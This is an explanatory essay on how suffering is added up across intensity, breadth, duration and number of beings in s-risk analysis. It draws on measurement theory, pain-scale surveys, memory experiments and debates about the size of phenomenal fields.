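# How Total Suffering Is Added Up Across Intensity, Breadth and Duration in S-Risk Analysis

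## S-risks and the idea of a total amount of suffering

An s-risk, or suffering risk, is a risk of events that would bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts. *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor for the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives this definition and credits Brian Tomasik with essentially coining the term in 2013. The concept grew out of work on existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. Althaus and Gloor objected that this category groups extinction with futures full of misery, although extinction is not the worst possible outcome under many value systems.

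No catastrophe of this size has ever occurred, so the scenarios in the literature are speculative. Space settlers might carry wildlife to other planets, along with the predation and disease that wild animals suffer on Earth. A future civilization might run vast numbers of digital minds that can feel pain, or a dictator with advanced technology might inflict suffering on purpose. Anthony DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, sorts such cases into incidental s-risks, where suffering is a side effect; agential s-risks, where it is intended; and natural s-risks, where it comes from natural processes alone. To judge how much worse one of these outcomes would be than another, analysts have to combine an enormous number of separate experiences into a single quantity, usually by adding them up.

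### Two definitions and their yardsticks

An older definition compares s-risks with past suffering. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2017 talk *S-risks*, Max Daniel defined them as risks of severe suffering on a cosmic scale, "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth ...". The published text now opens with the newer wording, but similar definitions to Daniel's are still used. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes s-risks as involving astronomical amounts of suffering that could far exceed all suffering in human history. This threshold is lower than Daniel's if it excludes animal suffering.

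In the newer definition, Althaus and Gloor use "significant" to mean significant relative to expected future suffering, and they count only suffering that is "action-relevant". DiGiovanni explains that expected suffering is the average amount across possible futures, weighted by probability, and that action-relevant suffering is suffering that intelligent life from Earth may have some control over.

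The two definitions can classify the same event differently. Let all the suffering on Earth so far be 1 unit, and suppose the future has a 1% chance of containing 1,000,000 units of action-relevant suffering and a 99% chance of containing 100 units. The expected amount is then 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 0.99 × 100 = 10,099 units. An event that causes 100 units of severe suffering plausibly meets the older definition, because it causes 100 times as much suffering as Earth has contained so far. It would hardly meet the newer one, because it amounts to only about 1% of expected future suffering. Without Daniel's word "severe", however, the older definition would even cover occasional headaches in a galaxy of contented people, if there were enough of them. A drawback of the newer definition is that it depends on the forecast. Two people who agree on how much suffering an event would cause may still disagree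 about whether it is an s-risk, because one expects a much worse future than the other.

Both definitions require amounts of suffering that can be compared. The older one needs a total for Earth's past and a total for the event, and the word "vastly" implies that the ratio between them is meaningful, as well as their order. The newer one also needs an expected value, which is calculated by multiplying amounts of suffering by probabilities and adding the products. This is impossible if suffering can only be ranked, for example as bad, worse and worst.

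S-risk analysis totals suffering alone, without subtracting happiness. Althaus and Gloor describe an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10³⁵ happy ones. They count it as an s-risk even though the happy beings outnumber the unhappy ones by ten billion to one, but they do not count it as an existential risk. People who also value happiness need this total before they can ask how much happiness would counterbalance the suffering. People who care only about reducing suffering can use the same total without considering happiness.

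### Intensity, breadth, duration and number

Daniel's Center on Long-Term Risk talk, *S-risks*, divides the size of a risk into scope, the number of individuals affected, and severity, how bad the outcome is for one of them. Severity combines the intensity of the suffering with its duration.

When a toothache sharpens over an evening, its intensity rises. Intensity here means how bad a feeling is at one moment and in one part of an experience. An experience is everything that one subject feels at one moment, so the sufferer's experience includes the toothache, the light in the room, the sound of the television and perhaps some worry about the dentist.

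Suppose someone's left arm aches, and then their right arm begins to ache just as badly. They are worse off than before, even if neither ache is more intense than the first one was, because their suffering has gained in breadth. Philosophers use the term "phenomenal field" for the whole space of what a subject feels at once, including the visual field. Breadth can mean either the size of this field or how much of it suffering fills. In the example, the field stays the same size, but suffering fills more of it.

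If the aches go on until morning instead of stopping at midnight, the duration increases. If the patient in the next bed has the same aches through the same night, the number of sufferers increases, but the first patient's night is no worse. The number of sufferers corresponds to Daniel's scope, and the other three factors together make up severity.

### The additive formula

The additive formula combines these factors. Take one being at one moment, and add up the intensity of suffering across all the parts of its phenomenal field. Add up the results over all the moments for which the being exists. Then do the same for every other being and add the beings together. In symbols:

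$$
S = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \int_{0}^{T_i} \int_{F_i(t)} s_i(x,t)\, dx\, dt
$$

Here $N$ is the number of beings, $T_i$ is how long being $i$ exists, $F_i(t)$ is its phenomenal field at time $t$, and $s_i(x,t)$ is the intensity of its suffering at point $x$ of that field. $s_i$ is zero where there is no suffering. Pleasure also counts as zero, because $S$ adds up suffering without subtracting pleasure.

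Integrating over time is an old idea. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, named intensity and duration as the two dimensions of pleasure, and the economists William Stanley Jevons and Francis Edgeworth later expressed this idea in calculus. Skyrms and Narens (2019) apply it to pain in *Measuring the hedonimeter*, where the total pain of a purely painful episode is the integral of pain intensity over time. They assign one intensity to each moment, whereas the inner integral in the formula above calculates the badness of each moment from the parts of the experience.

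When nothing varies, the integrals turn into multiplication. Suppose that each of $N$ beings suffers at a constant intensity $I$, over a constant breadth $B$ of its field, for a time $T$. The inner integral is then $I \times B$, the integral over time makes it $I \times B \times T$, and adding up $N$ identical beings gives

$$
S = N \times I \times B \times T.
$$

If one arm counts as one unit of breadth, two patients who each have an ache of intensity 2 in both arms for six hours have a total of 2 × 2 × 2 × 6 = 48. On the additive formula, a single patient with an ache of intensity 8 in one arm for six hours has the same total, 1 × 8 × 1 × 6 = 48, though many people will feel that the two situations are not equally bad. If the ache in one arm of one of the two patients stops after three hours, the factors are no longer constant and the total has to be calculated with the integral. Three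 hours at intensity 2 in one arm drop out, so the total falls by 6, to 42.

### What the formula assumes

A total amount of suffering is meaningful only if intensity can be measured on a ratio scale, each part and moment of suffering contributes separately, the suffering of all beings can be measured on one scale, and no amount is infinite.

A ratio scale, such as length, has a natural zero and an arbitrary unit. One plank is twice as long as another whether they are measured in inches or metres. Temperature in degrees Celsius has no natural zero, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. The zero matters when the numbers of sufferers differ. Suppose ten patients suffer at intensity 1 and two others at intensity 6, all for one hour and with equal breadth. The totals are 10 and 12, so the pair has more suffering. If the zero were arbitrary, one could add 1 to every intensity, which would change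 the totals to 20 and 14 and reverse the order. Skyrms and Narens locate a natural zero for feelings at the intensity where a longer episode is neither better nor worse than no episode. Ratios above zero are harder to establish. They quote an anonymous reviewer of Jevons, who complained in 1871 that it conveys no particular meaning to call the pleasure of a beefsteak to that of a glass of beer "as five to four".

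Separate contribution means that, once the intensities are fixed, each part and each moment adds its share regardless of the rest. The order of the moments therefore makes no difference to the total, as Skyrms and Narens point out. Most people's preference for dessert after the main course may seem to contradict this, but the reply on Bentham's behalf is that changing the order also changes how much pleasure each course gives, and the integral already includes that change. Likewise, if an ache in one arm dulls an ache in the other, or if dread makes the last hour of a night harder to bear, the intensities change and the formula can account for the effect. But someone who thinks the tenth hour of a pain counts for more than the first, even though it feels no worse, needs a different rule.

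The assumption that all beings count on one scale is probably the most contested. Measuring each person on a ratio scale does not provide a common scale, because each person's scale has its own arbitrary unit. In an example from Skyrms and Narens, one option gives Peter 5 units of pleasure and Paul 2, and another gives Peter 4 and Paul 3. Both sums are 7. If Peter's numbers are multiplied by 100, his pleasure is the same, but the sums become 502 and 403, and the first option appears better. Skyrms and Narens conclude that sums across people are meaningless on such scales. They propose using products instead, because a change of unit cancels out when two products are compared.

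Multiplying people's suffering together gives a strange result, as they acknowledge. If Adam and Eve have pains of 1 and 20 in one scenario and 5 each in another, the products are 20 and 25, so the rule ranks the first scenario as better even though Eve bears nearly all the pain. The rule also works only for a group of fixed size, because the units don't cancel when the number of people differs, as it does between s-risks. Products are therefore not much help here, and the additive formula needs a common unit.

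Scholars disagree about whether such a unit exists. The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2016) argues that calculating the balance of happiness and suffering across individuals requires a single "interpersonally additive ratio scale". On such a scale, one could say that Ann's suffering is twice as great as the happiness of each of Ben, Chloe and Diana, and that the total for the four is −2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 1. Knutsson reports that economists widely reject this degree of measurability and that philosophers are somewhat more optimistic. He does not believe such quantities exist, and he considers claims about amounts of happiness and suffering in the far future to be partly value judgements.

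Part of this objection does not apply to s-risks, because adding up suffering does not require weighing Ann's pain against Ben's pleasure. Knutsson notes that weaker claims about measurement would be enough if everyone under consideration suffered. But he is asking there whether the balance is positive or negative, which is trivial when nobody is happy. Ranking two large totals of suffering still requires comparing Ann's pain with Ben's.

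A rough comparison can be enough, at least when the numbers are far apart. According to DiGiovanni, people killed about 70 billion land animals for meat in 2020. The 10²⁵ unhappy beings in Althaus and Gloor's example are more than a hundred trillion times as many. Even if a typical one of those animals suffered a million times as much as a typical being in the example, the total suffering in the example would still be over a hundred million times as large. This is reassuring to someone who thinks there is a true ratio between the two kinds of suffering but is unsure what it is. It doesn't answer Knutsson, who doubts that such a ratio exists.

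Finally, every amount has to be finite. A toothache of intensity 1 that never ends has an infinite total, and so does one of intensity 10, so the formula cannot rank the second above the first. Infinite totals are also a problem for the newer definition of s-risk. If there is any chance, however small, of infinite action-relevant suffering, expected future suffering is infinite too, and no finite catastrophe is significant relative to it.

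## Putting intensity on a scale by trading it against duration

Doctors often ask patients to rate their pain from 0, for no pain, to 10, for the worst pain imaginable. Multiplying these ratings by minutes may not be a reliable way to compare total suffering, because a patient who rates one pain 8 and another 4 may only mean that the first was worse while it lasted. The squares of the ratings, 64 and 16, would express that just as well, and no pain would still be 0. If the pain rated 8 lasts 10 minutes and the pain rated 4 lasts 25, the original ratings give totals of 80 and 100, so the longer pain is worse. The squares give 640 and 400, so the shorter pain is worse.

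A natural zero, such as the one Skyrms and Narens describe, is therefore not enough to determine which pain is worse overall. The shorter pain is worse if it is more than 2.5 times as bad per minute as the longer one, and we cannot tell from the ratings whether it is.

Duration is measured on a ratio scale, so trading intensity against duration can put intensity on a ratio scale too. If someone judges one minute of pain A to be exactly as bad as ten minutes of pain B, then A is ten times as bad per minute. If B counts as 1, A counts as 10. Other pains can be given numbers by comparing them with B in the same way.

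The numbers are useful only if the judgements are consistent. If one minute of A is as bad as ten minutes of B, and one minute of B is as bad as three minutes of C, then one minute of A should be as bad as thirty minutes of C. An hour of A should also be as bad as ten hours of B. Someone who instead judges it to be as bad as a hundred hours of B has no fixed exchange rate between the two pains. The method also gives no number for A if, as some philosophers believe, no amount of B could be as bad as a minute of A.

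Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that has compared pleasure and pain across animal species, treats the value of an experience as its duration multiplied by its intensity. It leaves open whether duration means clock time or time as the subject feels it. It also concedes that nobody yet has a good objective measure of intensity. This is a large part of why trading pains against time is appealing.

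### Edgeworth's curve and the conditions behind it

In 1881 Edgeworth imagined a "psychophysical machine" that records the intensity of a person's pleasure as a curve over time. The quantity of happiness between two times is then the area between the curve and the zero line. Measuring this area requires a unit of intensity as well as a unit of time. For intensity, Edgeworth proposed the just perceivable increment of pleasure, and he assumed that all such increments were equal, whatever the pleasure and whoever felt it.

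Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, derived an area of this kind from weaker assumptions. They start from "instant utility", a record of how good or bad each moment feels. They assume only that someone can rank moments from best to worst and recognise a neutral one, not that anyone can measure instant utility on a ratio scale. They also assume a ranking of whole episodes that meets three conditions.

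First, neutral time makes no difference to the total. An hour of toothache followed by an hour of feeling neither good nor bad is exactly as bad as the toothache alone. Second, improving any moment never makes the episode worse. Third, replacing one part of an episode with a better part makes the whole episode better, whatever comes before or after. If ten minutes at the dentist are worse than an hour of headache, they are still worse when each follows a sleepless night.

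Together with a technical requirement of continuity, these conditions hold if and only if the following quantity ranks the episodes correctly:

$$
V = \int_{0}^{T} v(u(t))\, dt
$$

Here $u(t)$ is instant utility at time $t$, which is negative for pain, and the function $v$ converts instant utility into value. The function never falls as instant utility rises, and it gives a neutral moment the value 0.

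The proof shows where the integral comes from. Cut the longest possible episode into at least three equal intervals, say of an hour each, and keep instant utility constant within each one. By the third condition, the ranking of what happens in some hours does not depend on what happens in the others. The economist William Gorman had shown in 1968 that one can represent such a ranking by giving each hour a number and adding the numbers up:

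$$
V_1(x_1) + V_2(x_2) + \dots + V_n(x_n)
$$

The condition about neutral time rules out counting the same toothache for more in the fifth hour than in the first. Under this condition, an hour of toothache is equally bad on its own, with four neutral hours before it, or with four neutral hours after it. The toothache must therefore add the same number wherever it falls, so the functions $V_1$ to $V_n$ are all the same. As the intervals become shorter, the sum approaches an integral.

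Once neutral is set to zero, Gorman's result also determines the numbers up to a choice of unit. The function $v$ is therefore a ratio scale, although the only inputs were rankings and a neutral point. The extra information comes from duration. If one minute of A ranks level with ten minutes of B, then $v(A) = 10\,v(B)$, whatever ratings the patient gave. This also answers the reviewer who mocked Jevons for comparing a beefsteak to a glass of beer "as five to four". The phrase would mean that four minutes of the steak are worth as much as five minutes of the beer.

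Kahneman and colleagues add a stronger condition under which one can integrate the ratings themselves. It requires that raising instant utility in two episodes by the same number of points for the same length of time never changes which episode is better. If this holds, $v$ is a straight line. For a pain scale, it would mean that easing a pain from 9 to 8 for an hour does exactly as much good as easing one from 2 to 1 for an hour, which is a strong assumption to make about ratings from a hospital questionnaire.

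Their theory has other limits. It covers only episodes up to some maximum length, so it does not extend to endless suffering. It also requires the scale of instant utility to keep the same calibration throughout, and they expect this to fail in comparisons as remote as those between a person's experiences as a baby and as an adult. Finally, somebody has to judge whether one minute of A is as bad as ten of B, because the theorem does not show this.

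### Whether badness rises faster than intensity

In *Suffering and Moral Responsibility* (1999), Jamie Mayerfeld argues that the urgency of preventing suffering rises faster than its intensity does. He would endure far more than four hours of one kind of suffering to avoid a single hour of another that is four times as intense. Thomas Hurka has defended a similar view, that each extra unit of a pain's intensity adds more badness than the last.

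Whether this rejects the additive formula depends on what "four times as intense" means. Intensity in the formula already means how bad the suffering is, whereas Mayerfeld is talking about how strong it feels, or its "felt strength". His claim is then that badness rises faster than felt strength.

Suppose two analysts agree about every trade between a mild, a moderate and a severe pain, but disagree about how strong the pains feel:

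| Pain | Minutes of mild pain that are as bad as one minute of it | Felt strength, first analyst | Felt strength, second analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Severe | 16 | 4 | 16 |

The first analyst concludes, as Mayerfeld might, that badness is the square of felt strength, while the second concludes that it is proportional to felt strength. But they will always agree about which of two episodes is worse, because both count an hour of severe pain as sixteen hours of mild pain. If the trades were the only way to find out how strong a pain feels, the first analyst would have no grounds for the strengths 1, 2 and 4. Badness would be proportional to felt strength by definition, and Mayerfeld's claim would be empty.

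An independent measure of felt strength would make Mayerfeld's claim testable. If it put the severe pain at 4 and people still traded one minute of it for sixteen minutes at strength 1, he would be right about those people's values, but if they traded it for only four minutes, he would be wrong. The additive formula can fit either result, because the function $v$ need not be linear. It is a mistake, though, to put felt strength into the formula in place of badness. If badness is the square of strength, an hour at strength 4 totals 16 and ten hours at strength 1 total 10, so the shorter pain is worse. Using strength itself gives totals of 4 and 10, which makes the longer pain appear worse.

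It is unclear what the independent measure could be. One option is to ask people directly how many times stronger one pain feels than another. According to Kahneman and colleagues, psychologists have long done this for loudness, and reports of pain from electric shocks follow similarly orderly curves. But a person who wonders whether a burn hurts three times as much as a bruise may well be thinking about how many bruises they would accept instead. Felt intensity may not even be a single dimension of experience. The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda, *Mind and Value*, lists this as an open question.

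Brain activity is another possible measure of pain intensity. Rethink Priorities mentions recent evidence that gamma oscillations, which are fast brain rhythms, may track differences in pain intensity in humans and other mammals. But even a signal that always rose with pain would need calibration, since a signal twice as large might accompany a pain much more than twice as strong.

Edgeworth's just perceivable increments, at least, do not depend on anyone's trades between intensity and duration. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, imagine an experimenter who adds tiny amounts of pain to a person who starts with none, counting one step each time the person notices a difference. The total when the person loses consciousness, or stops noticing any change, would measure how wide the range of pain is. They use the example to argue that this width is a fact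 about experience and does not depend on the markings on a scale.

But the steps may not be equal. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy allow that people might notice a pain getting worse only when it grows by a constant percentage, and that smaller increases could still hurt. If the percentage is 10, it takes about 24 steps to get from strength 1 to strength 10 and about 48 to get from strength 1 to strength 100. If intensity is counted in steps, a pain of strength 100 is then only twice as intense as a pain of strength 10. Someone who trades one minute at strength 100 for ten minutes at strength 10 would seem to share Mayerfeld's view, even though the trade is exactly proportional when intensity is measured by strength.

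### Whether pain scales are closer to logarithmic

If a scale from 0 to 10 is read literally, the worst pain is ten times as intense as a pain rated 1. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy propose that the real range is at least a hundredfold for both pain and pleasure. In 2019 they surveyed workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and kept 97 of 110 responses after removing those that looked automated or careless. Respondents rated their most painful and second most painful experiences on a slider from 0 to 10, then stated how many times worse the most painful one had been.

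Among the 77 people with unambiguous answers, the median ratio was 2, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1.5 to 5. The slider scores were much closer together, averaging 9.1 and 7.7. Of the 65 respondents whose answers allowed a direct comparison, 86% stated a ratio larger than the ratio of their two slider scores. This is fairly good evidence that scores near the top of the scale understate the differences between people's worst pains.

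The survey is weaker evidence for a hundredfold range. Six or seven doublings make a factor of about 100, and Gómez-Emilsson and Percy find it plausible that the worst pains lie that many steps above the mildest. But they did not ask about mild pains, so the lower steps are extrapolation. They also ran simulations in which people's experiences followed either a bell curve or a lognormal distribution, which produces more extreme values, and the lognormal version matched the stated ratios better. But those ratios may not be ratios of intensity, because someone asked how many times worse a week of kidney stones was than a broken finger may count the extra days as well as the extra pain.

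Other evidence suggests that people use much of the scale in equal steps. In a pilot survey by the Happier Lives Institute, 56% of respondents reported treating a 0 to 10 scale as linear, though the questions were about life satisfaction, not pain. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest a compromise in which the scale is roughly linear up to about 8 and compressed above that. They recommend testing conclusions on the assumption that the stretch from 8 to 10 covers as much as 0 to 8. An hour at 10 would then count as much as two hours at 8, instead of an hour and a quarter on a fully linear scale.

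A few pain scales are logarithmic by design. On the KIP scale for cluster headaches, a 10 is ten times as intense as a 5. The entomologist Justin Schmidt, who rated insect stings from personal experience, suggested reading each step on his index as a factor of ten, so that ten honey bee stings equal one harvester ant sting. His rule is a trade between intensity and the number of stings, rather than duration. It provides a weight for the additive formula, but it is not evidence that badness grows faster than felt intensity.

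The steepness of the scale can determine which of two conditions counts as causing more suffering. Cluster headaches are attacks of severe pain behind one eye that usually last between 15 minutes and three hours. *Cluster headache is one of the most intensely painful human conditions* (Burish, Pearson and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 1,604 patients, who rated the pain 9.7 out of 10 on average. The 308 who had experienced labour pain rated it 7.2, and the 663 who also had migraines rated those 5.4. Since 72% of the patients rated cluster headaches 10, many might have gone higher on a longer scale.

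Migraine is far more common than cluster headache. Roughly 3 million adults have cluster headaches in a given year and spend perhaps 2.4% of their time in attacks, which adds up to about 72,000 person-years of pain. About 1.16 billion people have migraines and spend roughly 8.5% of their time in attacks, which adds up to nearly 99 million person-years, or almost 1,400 times as much.

Suppose every attack were as painful as the patients' average rating for its type. On a linear scale, an hour of cluster headache would count 9.7 / 5.4 ≈ 1.8 times as much as an hour of migraine, and migraine would cause vastly more suffering in total. On the KIP scale, the gap of 4.3 points would make an hour of cluster headache count about 7 times as much, and migraine would still cause far more suffering. If each point multiplied the intensity by ten, as on Schmidt's index, an hour of cluster headache would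 count about 20,000 times as much, and cluster headaches would cause some fifteen times as much suffering as migraine. The totals are equal when each point multiplies the intensity by a little over five. Nobody has established how much each point should multiply the intensity for these conditions. The ratings are uncertain too, because patients who record attacks in a diary often report less pain than patients who describe their attacks in general.

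### How people trade severity against time

The most direct test of the exchange rates would be to have people endure both a short severe pain and a long mild one, then choose which to repeat. Such experiments seem not to exist, or are at least very hard to find, partly because ethics boards would not allow pain as severe as in the cases that matter most.

Health economists come closest to trading intensity against duration when they ask, typically, how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with some condition. Someone who answers seven gives the condition a weight of 0.7, and the usual calculation applies this weight to any length of time. People's answers often don't fit that calculation. Stalmeier and colleagues (2007) found that many people would accept a severe condition for a limited time but would rather be dead than have it for longer. Craig and colleagues (2018),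 in *Quality-adjusted life-years without constant proportionality*, found that respondents saw moderately severe conditions as better than death, but that these conditions lost value when they lasted beyond a year.

If a condition felt equally bad at every moment, a fixed exchange rate could not produce this pattern. Each month with the condition would be either worse than being dead, making even one month too many, or better, making ten years preferable to one month. But respondents may expect the condition to become harder to bear. In a study by Gudex and Dolan (1995), one person said a month of a severe condition would be tolerable but ten years would not be bearable "for you or your family". The mention of family also shows that answers about health conditions reflect more than pain.

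People also differ in how they combine severity and duration. Jonker and Norman (2022) found that most participants in a choice experiment chose as if they added the two, while only a minority chose as if they multiplied them. As a theory of badness, adding has absurd results. A painless hour would score 0 + 60 = 60 and so count as worse than ten minutes of pain at severity 8, which would score 8 + 10 = 18. Adding would also break the condition that neutral time makes no difference. It is more likely a shortcut that people use in long questionnaires than a judgment about badness.

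It is also unclear whose judgements should count. The public rates severe impairments as worse than patients with those impairments do, and the gap grows with severity. The public may underestimate how well people adapt, or patients may have forgotten what good health was like. A person in extreme pain might accept decades of mild pain to make it stop, then regret the choice for most of those decades. Imagined comparisons are also biased, because a second of agony is easier to picture than ten years of backache.

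### Memory and the neglect of duration

Experiments on memory raise a more basic doubt about multiplying intensity by duration. Kahneman and colleagues review experiments in which people reported how they felt during an episode and evaluated it afterwards. In one, participants watched film clips, half of them unpleasant, in versions lasting about 45 or 120 seconds. Their later ratings of the unpleasant clips closely followed the average of how they felt at the worst moment and in the final moments. Once the researchers controlled for that average, the correlation between the ratings and duration was −0.02.

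Colonoscopy patients in Toronto showed the same pattern. They reported their discomfort every 60 seconds during procedures that lasted 23 minutes on average and varied widely in length. Their later ratings of total pain had a correlation of 0.67 with the average of their peak and final discomfort, but only 0.03 with duration. In a later trial with 682 patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about an extra minute in a randomly chosen half. The extra minute was uncomfortable, but for many patients it hurt less than the minutes before it, and these patients remembered the whole procedure as less bad.

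The cold-water experiment tested whether such memories also guide choices. In the short trial, 32 participants held one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15°C. When asked which trial to repeat, 69% chose the long one, including 17 of the 21 participants whose pain had clearly eased during the extra 30 seconds. Those 21 were still in pain at the end, averaging 4.4 on a scale to 14, down from 8.5 30 seconds earlier. When the experiment was repeated with 37 new participants, 65% chose the long trial.

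The long trial contained the same minute of pain as the short one, followed by 30 more seconds of pain. It is therefore worse on any scale that counts pain as bad, and choosing it led to more suffering whatever the ratio between 8.5 and 4.4. The participants' other behaviour suggests that duration does not simply matter less to people than the additive formula implies. They all took their hands out as soon as they could, and most correctly remembered which trial had been longer. In related experiments, people who compared records of a short and a long trial side by side almost always rejected the one with more pain.

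Kahneman and colleagues explain the results by supposing that memory stores something like a representative moment of an episode but not its length. This explanation is about memory, and a pain can be bad even if it isn't remembered. They describe a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which shocks him. He never remembers the shock, so he uses both equally often, but the mornings with the faulty toaster are still worse. A memory can also hurt or frighten someone later, and the additive formula counts that suffering when it occurs.

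This reply is convincing as a defence of duration, but it weakens much of the evidence about intensity, because the surveys of worst pains and of cluster headaches both relied on memory. If people remember how severe a pain was but not how long it lasted, they will ask for too many minutes of remembered mild pain in exchange for one minute of severe pain. This will give severe pain too much weight and make badness appear to rise faster than felt strength even if it does not. Kahneman and colleagues suggest asking people separately how long an episode lasted and how intense it was on average. This should reduce the bias, but the intensity rating still needs a ratio scale. It is also unclear how far the bias extends. All these experiments involved short episodes in which people were passive, and months of back pain may leave a different kind of memory.

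### When duration changes intensity

Pain can also become more intense because it lasts. In a process called sensitisation, continued stimulation can make the nerve cells that signal pain more reactive, so the same pressure or heat hurts more than it did at first. As pain becomes chronic, it also tends to involve more of the brain's emotional circuits, and knowing that a pain will not stop can make it harder to bear. Some critics infer that one cannot multiply intensity by duration, because the two are not independent.

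Suppose an injury hurts at intensity 2 for ten separate hours, with time to recover in between. The total is 2 × 10 = 20. If the same injury hurts for ten hours without a break, the intensity rises steadily from 2 to 6, so the average is 4 and the total is 40. The additive formula correctly counts the unbroken pain as twice as bad, as long as it uses the actual intensity at each moment. Multiplying the initial intensity by ten hours would wrongly assume that the pain stays constant. Kahneman and colleagues likewise require the record of each moment to include the effects of everything that came before it.

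A real counterexample would be a tenth hour of pain that felt exactly like the first and was still worse. But a defender could always answer that the tenth hour must have felt worse in some way the sufferer failed to report. Without a measure of intensity that does not depend on judgements about whole episodes, this answer would make the formula impossible to refute. Reports taken minute by minute, as in the colonoscopy studies, offer a partial check. If the reported intensity stayed constant for ten hours and people who understood the whole record still thought the last hour worse than the first, that would count against adding up moments.

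Sensitisation also complicates trading pain against time. Suppose one minute of A is as bad as ten minutes of holding a hand against something hot, and that the pain from the heat rises steadily from 1 to 3 over those ten minutes. The ten minutes contain 20 units of suffering, so A has an intensity of 20. An experimenter who assumed that the pain stayed at 1 would put A at 10. Short exposures with time to recover in between would keep the intensity steadier, and the theory allows separate episodes to be joined. This design would not work for the despair of someone whose pain never lets up, because the breaks would remove the despair.

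## Whether a broader experience contains more suffering

Trading pains against time gives a single number for everything a person feels at one moment. A scald that covers a whole arm would get a higher number than one the size of a coin, even if every patch of scalded skin hurt equally badly. We can't tell from these numbers how much of the difference comes from intensity and how much from breadth. People weighing only their own pains don't need to know, but the distinction matters for s-risks because the sufferers may have very different minds. A fruit fly might feel pain as intensely as a person does but have a much narrower experience.

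The economist Philip Trammell argued in October 2024 that minds differ in the size of their phenomenal fields, which he calls "experience size", and that people who compare species tend to overlook this. If two creatures feel equally intense pain throughout their fields, he thinks the one with the larger field suffers more.

### From the visual field to the phenomenal field

Trammell begins with sight. When someone closes one eye, darkness replaces part of the view, but that darkness is so hard to attend to while the other eye is open that the visual field seems to shrink. In a clearer example, a surgeon restores the sight of a woman's blind eye, and she sees everything she saw a moment earlier and more. Her visual field grows, but it doesn't double because the views from the two eyes overlap. The things she could already see don't shrink to make room.

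Since the visual field is part of the phenomenal field, her phenomenal field also grows if nothing else in it changes. Trammell then extends the idea to bodily sensation. A man who gains weight has more skin but no more sensory nerve cells, so an ice bath should feel about as bad to him as before. A man who has just lost an arm, and has no phantom limb, feels the cold in fewer places.

The amputation has to be recent, because the brain may later attend more to the remaining sensations. For the same reason, Trammell's view does not imply that deaf people have smaller experiences than hearing people. He thinks their experiences may be so much richer in other respects that their capacity for welfare is greater overall.

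The breadth of an experience is also different from its level of detail. Laser eye surgery, for example, sharpens the visual field without widening it. A brain might likewise use extra nerve cells to add detail rather than breadth, so the number of nerve cells does not directly measure breadth.

A patient with two aching arms can tell a doctor that the pain is intense in one and mild in the other, which suggests that parts of an experience have their own intensity, not only the experience as a whole. Since a second ache makes the patient worse off, Trammell concludes that an experience gets worse whenever one part of it feels worse and no part feels better.

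### Why a second ache need not double the suffering

The additive formula requires more than this, because it sums the intensities over all the parts. Trammell favours the sum but does not claim to have established it. He accepts that two equally bad aches might be only 1.5 times as bad as one.

If adding up suffering across a field is slightly inaccurate, the error becomes large when comparing fields of very different sizes. Suppose each doubling of the painful area multiplied suffering by 1.5. Four equally painful limbs would then be 2.25 times as bad as one, not four times. An area 1,024 times as large (ten doublings) would be only about 58 times as bad. More pain would still always be worse, as Trammell's argument requires, but the additive formula would make the 1,024-fold area seem almost 18 times as bad as it is.

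Asking people to compare pains that differ in breadth and duration could help to settle whether a broader pain contains more suffering for one person. If a minute with both arms aching is as bad as two minutes with one arm aching, the aches add up, but if it is only as bad as a minute and a half, the two aches together are less bad than their sum. The ache in each arm would have to feel the same in both conditions, which may be hard to arrange. Trammell finds that mild aches hardly affect each other but suspects that severe ones do. Participants could rate each arm separately as a check, although their ratings would have the usual faults of pain scales.

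But an experiment like this can only test what happens when suffering fills more of the same field. Trammell also needs to show that a large field full of pain contains more suffering than a small field full of pain.

### The split brain in the ice bath

Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the nerve fibres that connect the two halves of the brain. Trammell discussed such cases with Bob Fischer, the philosopher who led the comparison of species at Rethink Priorities. Both accept that the operation leaves two streams of experience, each with feeling in only one side of the body, and are willing to call the result two people. They disagree about how bad it would be to put the patient's body in an ice bath.

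On Fischer's view, it would be about 1.98 times as bad as for someone with an intact brain. Each of the two people can feel nearly all the kinds of pain that the original person could, about as intensely. Fischer deducts perhaps 1% because some sophisticated kinds of pain may need both halves of the brain, which gives 2 × 0.99 = 1.98. Trammell makes a similar deduction but also halves each person's suffering because each field is half as large, which gives 2 × 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.99. Both figures are Trammell's illustrations, and he adapted Fischer's from their discussion of a more gruesome example.

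Trammell and Fischer agreed, at least for the sake of argument, that when the brain is intact, pain throughout the body is about twice as bad as pain in half of it. They therefore agree that suffering is worse when it fills more of a given field. Trammell also accepts that a half-size field full of pain is only half as bad as a full-size field full of pain, but Fischer rejects this premise.

Trammell thinks that Fischer's position amounts to something like averaging pain over the field instead of adding it up. Suppose that a person's field consists only of two arms, each one unit in size, and that ice causes pain of intensity 1:

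| Case | Adding over each field | Averaging over each field |
|---|---|---|
| Intact brain, one arm in ice | 1 | 0.5 |
| Intact brain, both arms in ice | 2 | 1 |
| Split brain, both arms in ice | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

For the intact brain, both rules make two cold arms twice as bad as one. Cutting the brain leaves the sum at 2 but raises the total of the averages from 1 to 2. Apart from the 1% deduction, this increase explains the whole difference between 0.99 and 1.98.

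If the woman with the blind eye also has a toothache, averaging implies that restoring her sight reduces her suffering, because it adds a large painless region to her field. But her tooth hurts exactly as it did before, so it is hard to believe that she suffers less from it. If having more to look at makes her notice the tooth less, then the pain has become less intense, and adding would also count that as an improvement.

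Trammell also finds it suspicious that cutting a brain in two would nearly double its capacity for suffering, since the cut damages some of the brain's functions and brings it closer to being a pile of disconnected cells.

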